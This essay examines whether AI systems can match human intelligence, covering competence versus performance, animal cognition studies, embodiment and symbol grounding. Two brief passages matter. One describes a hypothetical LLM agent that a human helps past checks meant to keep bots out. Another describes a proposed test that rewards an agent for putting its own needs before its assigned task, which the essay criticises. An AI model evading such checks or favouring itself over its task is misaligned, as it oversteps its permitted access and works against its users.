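Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what someone does with it on a particular occasion). A student may fail an exam out of nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, shows how psychologists distinguish performance from competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at objects that seem to float without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised, so they may drop things because they cannot yet control their hands well. The same approach can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught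 sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability to learn language.

Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be equally fair, and suggests three ways to make them so:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network mislabel it. In one study, researchers looked for changes that would still fool networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The altered pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly, and who took a cat for a dog.
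- **Give people machine limits.** A network called a pattern of visual noise a "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one learns that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a suitable task.** People recognise a small piece of a photograph well until the piece shrinks below a critical size, and then suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but experimenters had chosen the pieces by testing people. With pieces chosen by testing networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

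In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to LLMs. They use "auxiliary oversight" to mean assuming that a model's failure always shows it lacks the ability, when something incidental may have caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is their term for assuming that a model has no real competence if it succeeds by a different method from people. A network that learned a general way of adding that people don't use could still add, whereas one that had only memorised a long list of sums would fail on any sum missing from the list.

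In one case, fairer test conditions removed people's advantage over language models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and models could match verbs to distant subjects in sentences such as "The nurses that the doctor near the windows admires are tired." Here "are" belongs with "nurses", although "doctor" and "windows" stand in between. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen then gave the models a similar introduction by putting a few examples into their prompt. They did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the human test.

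This defense of models can be abused, because people can blame any failure on the test conditions. Anyone who does so should therefore predict what will happen when the conditions change. In one dispute, models did worse at letter puzzles when experimenters scrambled the alphabet. Critics took this as a sign that the models could not reason by analogy, while defenders blamed the models' poor counting. If the defenders are right, a model with a counting tool should recover most of its score. If it does not, the critics' explanation becomes more likely.

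Reliability matters as well as competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, so a model that can do a task but often fails at it is still competent in their sense. But an employer or a patient has to rely on what a system does under ordinary conditions.

### Ayumu and the university students

Unequal conditions can also make an animal look better than people. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that young chimpanzees remembered briefly shown numerals better than human adults. They had taught six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in random places for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee or person then had to touch the squares in the order of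 the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average. The shortest display, 210 milliseconds, is too brief to look around the screen.

Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, was right about 79% of the time at 210 milliseconds, almost as often as at slower speeds. The nine university students got worse as the time grew shorter, and none came close to him at 210 milliseconds. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student, so the claim that chimpanzees outperform people on this test depended on a single animal.

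Ayumu had also practised far more than the students. Each chimpanzee completed ten sessions of 50 trials in the final test, after years of training with numerals, while each student completed one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that two people who practised the task reached Ayumu's accuracy. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reports that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students, who reached 90% accuracy, compared with about 80% for Ayumu.

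People kept repeating the original claim for years after it was corrected. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins admits that he repeated it on his blog in 2012, and he quotes Cook and Wilson's complaint that scientific and popular media had spread it uncritically.

The comparison with equally practiced humans leaves some questions about Ayumu's memory open. Matsuzawa later reported that Ayumu could do the task with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, with 80% accuracy, while Silberberg and Kearns tested people on only five numerals. Read and colleagues doubt that the task measures working memory at all, because the player can respond at once and may rely on a fading visual image. They estimate from other experiments that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for a human adult. Ayumu's impressive score on this one task was therefore poor evidence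 of the wider ability people took it to measure.

Comparisons of people with AI systems can have the same flaw. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the people are beginners, but the models may have trained on similar games. The comparison would be fairer if people could practice too, or if the games were unlike anything in the model's training.

### What the pigeons learned

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons hundreds of colour photographs, some of which had people in them. Pecking a key could earn food only when the picture contained a person. The people differed in age, clothing and position, and trees or other objects often hid part of them. The pigeons learned to peck much more when a picture contained a person, even if they had never seen that picture before.

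The pigeons could not have picked out the photographs containing people by memorising each one. Later experiments also made it unlikely that they relied on things that tend to accompany people, such as buildings. Pigeons could tell apart two pictures that were identical except for the presence of a person, and could still sort upside-down pictures. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) were interested in how an animal learns natural categories from examples. An animal that sees enough acorns and other objects somehow learns what distinguishes acorns in general.

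The pigeons therefore had a concept of a person in that they could sort new examples correctly. The experiment gives no evidence that they knew people have plans, or even that the flat shapes stood for the people who fed them. A visual category also differs from an abstract relation such as sameness, which depends on how two things compare and not on how either looks. Blaisdell and Cook (2005) describe earlier work in which two pigeons learned to report whether two pictures were the same or different. They were right only about 60–65% of the time with new pictures, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

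Image-recognition networks once showed a similar pattern. Firestone describes nine networks that could learn to tell whether one shape lay inside another, but performed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. He took this as a deep difference from people, because limits on vision and on the choice of answers could not explain it. Christina Funke and colleagues later trained a standard type of network to solve such problems well. The failure therefore came from the particular networks and their training, not from a limit on all networks of that type.

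Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right to use the pigeons as a warning against judging by output alone. The pigeons did have a real ability, but it would be wrong to infer that they also had everything that usually comes with it in people. Likewise, an LLM may rate news sources accurately even if it has none of a journalist's other skills.

### Crows, octopuses and aeroplanes

Some animals with very different nervous systems have developed similar abilities. Pothos and Widdows cite evidence that corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects. Yet the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds lack the six-layered cortex that covers a mammal's brain. A crow's brain weighs roughly 10 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400.

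Octopuses are even more distantly related to us. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a simple wormlike creature that lived more than 500 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million nerve cells, most of them in its arms. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses that had watched others attack either a red or a white ball usually attacked the same colour.

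Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergence. If crows and apes evolved advanced problem-solving separately, and crows do it without a mammalian cortex, then advanced problem-solving does not require one. This is better evidence for multiple realizability than the ferrets whose hearing cortex took over vision, because the ferrets were still using mammalian cortex. But the separation is not complete. Birds, mammals and octopuses all inherited nerve cells, and anatomists have found wiring in bird forebrains that resembles circuits in mammalian cortex.

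Convergence is much weaker evidence about machines, because crows, octopuses and apes all have bodies and all evolved. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) note that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents are embodied. They hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though not sufficient. But every agreed example also contains DNA, and few people would conclude that intelligence needs DNA. Because the sample includes no agents without bodies, it cannot show whether a body is necessary.

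People sometimes compare artificial intelligence to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. The comparison shows that engineers can achieve a natural result by other means, but it assumes that thinking resembles flying in two ways. Everyone agrees on what counts as flying, and the same laws of aerodynamics explain how birds and aeroplanes stay in the air. Intelligence has no equally accepted definition and no comparable theory. An aeroplane also carries far more than a bird but cannot land on a twig, so even a successful artificial version may not match the original in every respect.

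### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

When closely related species behave alike in similar situations, they have probably inherited a similar mechanism. Humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, so evolution would otherwise have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways in a short time. This inference is weaker for crows and weaker still for octopuses, because they are more distantly related to us. Their behaviour therefore reveals less about the mechanism behind it, but their success more strongly suggests that different mechanisms can produce the same ability.

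An LLM shares no ancestor with people, but it has learned from what they wrote. For this reason, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares such models to ghosts rather than animals. Unlike a crow, an LLM that solves a puzzle may have already read many descriptions of the puzzle and its solution.

The same behaviour can be strong evidence of an ability in a crow but weak evidence of it in an LLM, because the LLM may be able to produce the behaviour by adapting answers from its training text. As a hypothetical example, suppose that either would pass a test 90% of the time if it had the ability. If a crow without the ability would pass 5% of the time, a pass is 18 times as likely with the ability as without it. If an LLM without the ability would pass 60% of the time, a pass is only 1.5 times as likely with the ability as without it.

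In a typical false-belief test, Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves it to a cupboard. The test-taker must say where Anna will look. A model might answer "the drawer" because it has seen dozens of similar stories. It might also fail for an irrelevant reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model without training as an assistant may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Researchers therefore need unfamiliar stories and a suitable way to measure the answer.

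Researchers can partly make up for the lack of shared ancestry by looking inside the model. They can record every step of a network's calculation and change parts of it to see what happens, which is impossible with a living chimpanzee. In studies of small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2, researchers found that a network can have learned a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it. Judged by its test scores alone, the network would have seemed not to have learned the method. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining such studies with behavioural experiments.

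They also consider the objection that human cognition must be the right standard for LLMs because the models learned from human data. They accept human cognition as a place to start looking for abilities, but not as a list of requirements. This seems right, particularly for claims about human-level ability. Training on human text makes it harder to infer a human-like process from a human-like answer, but a correct solution to a new problem is still correct.

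### Animal tests for AI

Researchers have also given AI systems tests that psychologists designed for animals. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, put programs in a simulated arena where they had to find food and avoid danger. In some tests, the program had to go around a barrier to reach the food, or remember where the food had gone after it disappeared from view. Such tests require no language, and a program cannot pass them just by describing the right action.

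In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of the competition's programs with 52 children aged six to ten. The children and the programs did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were clearly better at finding detours, working out by elimination where food must be, and keeping track of objects they could no longer see. Both groups did badly at using tools.

In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues connected LLMs to the same arena without extra training for it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received pictures of their surroundings and wrote commands to move. They completed some of the tasks but did worse than children. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

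Even an up-to-date score would be hard to interpret unless researchers accounted for each player's limits, as Firestone warned when the competition was new. A child watches a continuous scene and presses keys, while an LLM may see one still picture at a time and have to estimate distances in words. If the model walks past the food, it may have forgotten where the food was, or it may have remembered but misjudged the turn. Testing it again with the food in plain view, at the same distance and angle, would help separate the two explanations.

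## Whether intelligence needs a body

Comparing species cannot settle whether intelligence needs a body, but philosophers and roboticists have other reasons to think it does. Their arguments mix three claims that need different evidence.

### Three claims about the body

The most modest claim is that the body shapes how human thought develops. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that people perceive the world through what their bodies can do in it. For example, a blind man who is used to his cane feels the kerb at the tip of the cane, rather than working out where it is from the pressure on his palm. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied this idea to AI. He pointed out that chairs would be useless if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, so knowing what a chair is depends partly on knowing how a human body bends and tires.

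A stronger claim is that the body does part of the thinking. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch defended a version of it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which describes cognition as something an organism does with its brain, body and surroundings together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* uses a scone to explain the difference between causing something and being part of it. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. Varela, Thompson and Rosch treat the body as part of thinking, like the baking powder, whereas most cognitive scientists treat it like the oven, as a cause of thinking that takes place in the brain.

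The strongest claim is that nothing without a body can be intelligent. Dreyfus sometimes went this far, as in his 1967 article "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". The roboticist Rodney Brooks built a research programme on this claim. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he says that an intelligent system's representations must be "grounded in the physical world" through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output do not count as grounding.

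Brooks supported this with robots such as Allen, which had sonar sensors and three layers of control. One layer kept it away from obstacles, another sent it in a new random direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered it towards distant places. Allen got around without a detailed internal map because it could keep checking the room with its sensors. But this method works only for things that are present. A person can also think about a unicorn, or about what would happen if someone cut down a tree, and no sensor can detect either.

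Brooks also argued from the history of life that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move, sense and survive. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. But the time natural selection took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Engineers built expert chess programs long before they built robots that could walk well. And even if reasoning is easy to add to a body, there may be other ways to get it. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying agents in real software environments such as operating systems and databases, roughly where LLM agents now work.

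### Kittens, walking machines and drawers

The best-known experiment on movement and development supports the weakest claim. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported on ten pairs of kittens whose exposure to light was strictly controlled. For three hours a day, one kitten in each pair walked around inside a striped drum while a system of bars moved the other in the same way in a basket. Both kittens saw much the same things. The experimenters then put them on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked each chose the shallow side in all twelve trials. The carried kittens chose at close to chance, and they also failed to stretch out their paws when lowered towards a table. After two days of running freely in the light, they behaved normally.

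The carried kittens had bodies but lacked a connection between their own movements and the changes in what they saw. A program that turns a simulated camera and receives the new view has that connection, so the experiment is better evidence that acting is valuable than that a biological or even robotic body is necessary. It also measured only how well vision guided the kittens' movement, not how well they solved problems.

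Walking machines show how a body can do work that a brain or computer would otherwise have to do. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built pairs of legs that walked down a gentle slope without a motor or computer. Gravity supplied the energy, and the shape and weight of the legs produced the rhythm. In 2005 Andy Ruina's group at Cornell University described a version with small motors that could walk on level ground. It used about as much energy as a person to move a given weight a given distance, while Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO used roughly sixteen times as much. ASIMO could still walk by relying on continuous computer control, so the well-designed body saved a lot of energy but was not necessary for walking.

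Researchers have also looked for the body's influence in language. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from themselves to press a button. People were faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved a hand towards themselves after reading "open the drawer". Glenberg and Kaschak concluded that understanding a sentence about an action involves the system that plans such actions.

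This result was not replicated. Eighteen laboratories published their plans and then repeated a version of the experiment, with Glenberg and Kaschak taking part. In the results, published in 2022, none found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Other evidence remains, such as the finding that reading the word "kick" activates brain areas that control the legs. But the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza object that this activity may only follow from understanding the word, just as thinking of a lemon can make someone's mouth water even though the watering is not part of what "lemon" means.

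One popular argument that the body is part of thinking weakens the case that thinking requires a body. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the same job as stored information in another person's brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reasoning depends on functionalism, the view that something counts as part of a mind because of the job it does. On that view, a body can be part of a mind, but so can anything else that does the same job.

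### People who cannot move or have no arms

Thinking about an action does not seem to require the ability to perform it. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza ran eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. These people could recognise, predict and remember other people's arm movements about as well as participants with typical arms could, though there was some variation between individuals.

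Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never walk. In 2002 Arne von Gontard and colleagues reported an average IQ of about 110 for 96 children and adolescents with the disease, compared with about 107 for 45 unaffected siblings and 104 for 59 other healthy children. Crawling and walking therefore cannot be essential for normal intelligence. The evidence is less clear for children with the most severe form, who can hardly move from early infancy. Some later studies have found that these children do worse, but they are also hard to test and often have serious breathing problems.

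People with locked-in syndrome can usually move only their eyes, most often because of a stroke in the brainstem. When the damage is limited to the brainstem, they do about as well as healthy people on tests of memory and reasoning. Adult thinking can therefore continue with almost no movement. However, these people learned to think while they could still move, so their case provides little evidence about whether thinking can develop without movement.

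These studies show that people can lose much of what supposedly makes a body important, including hands, walking and nearly all voluntary movement, and remain intelligent. But the people studied all still had living bodies that supplied sensations, hunger and pain.

### Madeleine and tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle, "tacit knowledge". If most human skill is tacit and depends on the body, a machine that learns from text will not acquire it. Dreyfus believed this, but the sociologist Harry Collins challenged him with a case described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks.

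The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a sixty-year-old woman with cerebral palsy who had been blind from birth. She had never used her hands for anything and could not read Braille, but other people had read to her all her life, and Sacks found her intelligent, eloquent and very well informed. The sociologist Harry Collins concluded from her case that a person can acquire most of a society's common sense by listening and talking. He argued that someone who had never held a tennis racket could learn to discuss tennis as players do by spending enough time talking with them. He called this fluency "interactional expertise", meaning mastery of the language of a practice without the ability to perform it.

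Collins later tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades but did not do their research. He and a physicist in the field answered the same seven questions, and nine gravitational-wave researchers compared the answers. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins's were.

Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was not a case of intelligence without a body. She had feelings, her body had an inside and an outside, and other people could move her around in the world. This is true, but it is a much weaker position than his original one. If such a body and some feelings are enough, people can understand talk about the detailed bodily skills he had emphasised without having those skills. Years of talk had not taught Madeleine to use her hands, however. Sacks reported that she learned after the nurses began leaving her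 food slightly out of reach, so that she had to reach for it, and that she went on to model heads in clay.

Mastering the language and judgement of a practice, as opposed to performing it, therefore seems to take very little bodily ability, though nobody knows whether it could take none. Collins does not expect machines to catch up by reading alone. He separates balancing on a bicycle, which a machine with suitable sensors can do, from cycling in traffic, which also depends on knowing what other road users expect. He thinks that machines lack this social knowledge because they do not grow up in a society, and that a robot body would therefore not solve the problem.

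### The case for necessity

Two recent works make a broader case. Besides the lack of bodiless examples, Fellous and colleagues base their hypothesis that general intelligence requires a body on what an agent learns by exploring and changing its surroundings. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, treats embodiment as one of 23 requirements and draws on law, economics and anthropology as well as AI research. Their reasons combine into an argument with four premises:

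1. A generally intelligent system can become competent in any kind of domain, including unfamiliar ones.
2. This requires an understanding of objects, causes and values that fits the world.
3. A system can gain such an understanding only by acting in the world, under its constraints, and experiencing the results.
4. Only a system with a body can do this.

Therefore, a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent.

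The first premise is a demanding definition, since no single person has become competent in every domain. The second is plausible. Most of the evidence concerns the third. Bakshi cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to the front of the brain could reason logically but made disastrous decisions. Damasio explained this with "somatic markers", bodily signals such as a tightening stomach that warn people away from bad choices.

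In one experiment by Damasio's group, people chose cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but lost $250 overall for every ten cards, and the other two paid $50 a card and gained $250. Healthy people began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad decks and learned to avoid them. Patients with brain injuries did neither, but their injuries might have caused the two failures separately. In 2001, North and O'Carroll gave the same task to people whose spinal cords were damaged at the neck. These people did as well as uninjured people, although their brains received far fewer signals from the body. Some signals still reach the brain through other nerves and the blood, so the finding weakens Damasio's explanation without refuting it.

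The fourth premise depends on what counts as a body. Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems if they have a form with physical constraints, act on their surroundings and receive feedback. By this definition, a program in a physics simulation can be embodied without a physical body. If simulated bodies count, the argument rules out only systems that never act in a world with something like physics. If only living or mechanical bodies count, the argument needs evidence that simulated experience cannot substitute for having one, and neither work provides any. Fellous and colleagues also allow that LLMs may already show "simulated" general intelligence, as opposed to "actual" general intelligence. If the simulated kind solves the same problems, the difference does not affect whether machines can reach the human level.

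Bakshi acknowledges that the strong claim "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the moderate claim that experience with a body provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. He also points out that language models that control robots learn concepts from text and pictures before they learn to move, whereas children learn to move first. He gives no evidence, however, that this order limits what a system can eventually do.

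As a test, he predicts that no single advance in design will improve bodily tasks and abstract reasoning by similar amounts within one generation of models. A model that improved on both by amounts within a factor of two, with the same weights and no special tuning, would refute him. But this would test whether the two abilities develop separately, not whether reasoning needs a body. If abstract reasoning kept improving while bodily skill did not, his prediction would succeed, but the claim that reasoning needs a body would seem less plausible.

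### Four abilities without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that a system without a body could have each of them. They think all except prediction require grounding, a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them, but that a system can have grounding without a body.

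Ma and Narayanan define motivation as ranking some situations above others and acting to reach the better ones, as a chess program does when it prefers a winning position. They regard survival as just one very difficult, long-lasting goal. Someone who agrees with Varela would object that an animal's goals are its own because it dies if it fails, whereas a program's goals come from its designers. Ma and Narayanan avoid this objection by treating the ability to create new goals as a human trait that intelligence does not require. That is reasonable for a system that carries out tasks people give it, but it leaves open whether a system with no needs would ever look for problems worth solving.

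Their case is strongest for prediction, since LLMs predict text well enough to pass versions of Turing's game. They go too far in saying statistics alone can accurately predict any digital signal, because no system, with or without a body, can predict a recording of fair coin tosses.

On their account, a system can understand causes only by changing something and observing the result, as a software agent does when it edits one line of a program and reruns the tests. This fits the kitten experiment, in which the important difference was whether an animal controlled its own movement. The requirement may be too strict, because people learn that smoking causes cancer without running a trial, and an LLM can read about interventions that others carried out. Having a body does not guarantee causal understanding either. Bakshi observes that a system could connect every word to the right object and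 still know only which things tend to occur together.

Learning from experience does not need a body, since programs have become better than any human at Go by playing against themselves. Current LLMs are worse at learning from experience because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. A robot with fixed weights would have the same weakness, so the lack of a body is not the cause.

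Showing that each ability is possible without a body does not show that one system could have all four at a human level. The Go program, for example, learns but cannot hold a conversation. To fill this gap, Ma and Narayanan imagine an LLM agent that earns money online by selling code and data processing, trying different methods and expanding the ones that make money. A human assistant transfers the money, verifies the agent's identity and gets it past checks designed to keep bots out. The assistant contributes no ideas, but supplies a legal identity and does physical tasks when necessary. The example therefore suggests that a bodiless system could do the thinking, but not that it could do everything a person does without human help.

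They also concede that a body might be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects fall or slip, although a system could in theory learn it from video. They add that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That holds under their definition, but a system without it would not match people across a list of tasks that included repairing a sink. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, but so far the AI systems with the broadest abilities have been language models, not robots.

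### Bodies that monitor themselves

A newer proposal is that AI lacks an inner sense of its own condition. *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) announced a paper on the subject in the journal *Neuron*. An earlier version of that paper, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), separates external embodiment, which means interacting with the world, from "internal embodiment", which means continuously tracking one's own internal state. A human body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits. Hunger and tiredness signal that something needs attention, and they also affect what a person notices and remembers. An LLM can describe hunger but has no comparable internal state to maintain.

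Kadambi and colleagues argue that current models struggle with bodies, using as evidence a point-light display, which shows about a dozen dots at the joints of an otherwise invisible person. Gemini 2.0 mistook one such picture for a constellation. Some later models recognised the figure, but every model tested failed when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* attributes the human advantage to a lifetime of moving around.

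The same article says even newborns can recognise such figures, which undermines this explanation. Newborns have never walked, so an inherited tendency to notice moving bodies is more likely. The people born without arms also recognised arm movements they had never made. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect better training and design to fix failures like these, and the models they tested are now old.

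They also argue that internal embodiment would make AI safer. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior researchers, says that a system whose mistakes don't harm its internal state has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident ones. But people are often overconfident even though their mistakes can harm them. A drive to maintain itself could also make a system less safe. One of the proposed tests rewards an agent for resting or finding food even when this conflicts with its assigned task, and few users would want an AI system to put its own needs first.

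The proposal may not require a body. According to UCLA Health, the internal signals could track uncertainty, confidence and processing load, all of which ordinary software can measure. Kadambi and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's distress affected the other. If simulated needs can produce this behavior, it does not require living tissue.

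The other tests Kadambi and colleagues propose would check whether a system shares resources with an agent in distress and whether it can monitor its own states. A good score would show that the system had something like internal embodiment, but not that this made it more intelligent. To test that, researchers could train several copies of a model on the same data and give only some of them lasting internal signals that affect their behaviour. If Kadambi and colleagues are right, those copies should do better on tasks they weren't trained for, such as recognising rotated point-light figures or admitting uncertainty.

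The advantage should disappear when researchers replace the internal signals with random numbers, since otherwise the extra memory might explain it. It should also be larger than the gain from spending the same computing power on more videos of people moving. Passing all these tests would show only that internal signals help, not that intelligence requires them.

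## Whether words can have meaning without senses

A model that learns only from text may not be able to acquire the grounding that Ma and Narayanan require, because it never encounters the things its words stand for. If its words therefore mean nothing, it may be unable to do some of what people do with words.

### The dictionary and the Chinese room

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese words, which the learner would also have to look up. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is the question of how symbols could have meaning of their own, not just the meaning human readers find in them.

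Harnad thought the senses could give words their meaning. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed that sense organs produce "iconic" representations, which preserve the shape of what a person sees or hears, and that the mind reduces these to "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that distinguish one category from another. Names for those categories are the first grounded words, and people can define other words by combining them. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise a zebra at first sight.

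Even if some words must be learned through the senses, as Harnad argues, most of a vocabulary can come from text. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Harnad and colleagues treated a dictionary as a network of words that define other words. Because definitions are circular, nobody could learn every word from them alone, but someone who already knew a suitable small set of words could work out all the others. The same group later estimated that the smallest such set is about 1% of the dictionary.

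Harnad's problem grew out of the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that look like a native speaker's. His argument has four premises:

1. A computer program only tells a machine how to manipulate symbols according to their shape.
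2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow such a program by hand and give perfect answers.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. If following the program does not give the person understanding, it cannot give a computer understanding either.

Therefore, no computer understands a language just because it runs the right program.

The "systems reply" rejects the fourth premise. The person only does the job of a computer's processor, and the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and still not understand a word of Chinese. But his head might then contain a second system that understands Chinese and shares almost nothing with the one that speaks English. Intuition is a poor guide to whether this is as absurd as it sounds, because no one could do that much computation in their head. GPT-3, a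 model from 2020, has more than 100 billion weights, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need over 3,000 years to produce one token.

The "robot reply" puts the computer in a robot with cameras and wheels. Searle said that the camera signals would reach the room as more symbols, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes his similar response to neural networks, the "Chinese gym", in which many people pass symbols around and none of them understands Chinese. The problem with his answer to the robot reply is that the brain does not receive light either, only nerve impulses from the eyes. Searle believed that the biology of the brain makes the difference, so his real objection is to computation itself, and giving a computer senses would not answer it.

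The second premise matters most for human-level ability. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so even if he is right about understanding, his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) adds that Searle never explains what understanding is, whereas Harnad asked a narrower question and expected engineers to be able to answer it.

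### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the bolder claim that the replies of a system trained only on text would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. In their story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only offer vague praise. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means.

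The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker uses it to convey, which concerns something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only linguistic form, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone does not show which things or intentions go with which expressions.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. Some conversations require meaning, so a sufficiently sensitive test will expose the model.

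The first premise depends partly on how we define meaning. Someone who thinks a word's meaning also lies in its relations to other words will say the octopus has learned some of that meaning.

Text contains more information than the second premise implies. Bender and Koller claimed that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, could not learn what the programs do when they run. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes tests that specify the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accepted that such tests supply partial grounding, but said that a human would have to equip the learner to recognise them. But in pretraining, an LLM has to predict the specified output like any other text, without anyone marking it. Ordinary writing also contains records of what happened when somebody tried something, such as a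 recipe followed by complaints that the cake collapsed.

The fifth premise has held up worst. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, LLMs often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. LLMs are trained on what millions of people have written about levers, ropes and bears, while the octopus had heard only two people. A learner that finds general patterns also does not need to memorise every reply. Bender and Koller had predicted that more text would not help, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

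Bender and Koller could still say that the advice has no meaning until A reads it. This keeps the fourth step but gives up the prediction that made their argument different from Searle's. The third premise is also sound in one respect, because an octopus that had never seen a coconut could not pick one out from a row of objects. Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn some meaning if its training connects words with photographs or other data, so their argument does not cover the many current models that also learn from pictures.

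### How text could connect to the world

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) reduces the argument that LLMs cannot think to two premises: LLMs lack senses, and thought requires them. He rejects the second by imagining a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man floating in the air who sees and touches nothing, not even his own limbs, but still knows that he exists. A pure thinker could apparently judge that one plus one is two, or prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could form hypotheses about whatever causes its thoughts, but it could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "dancing".

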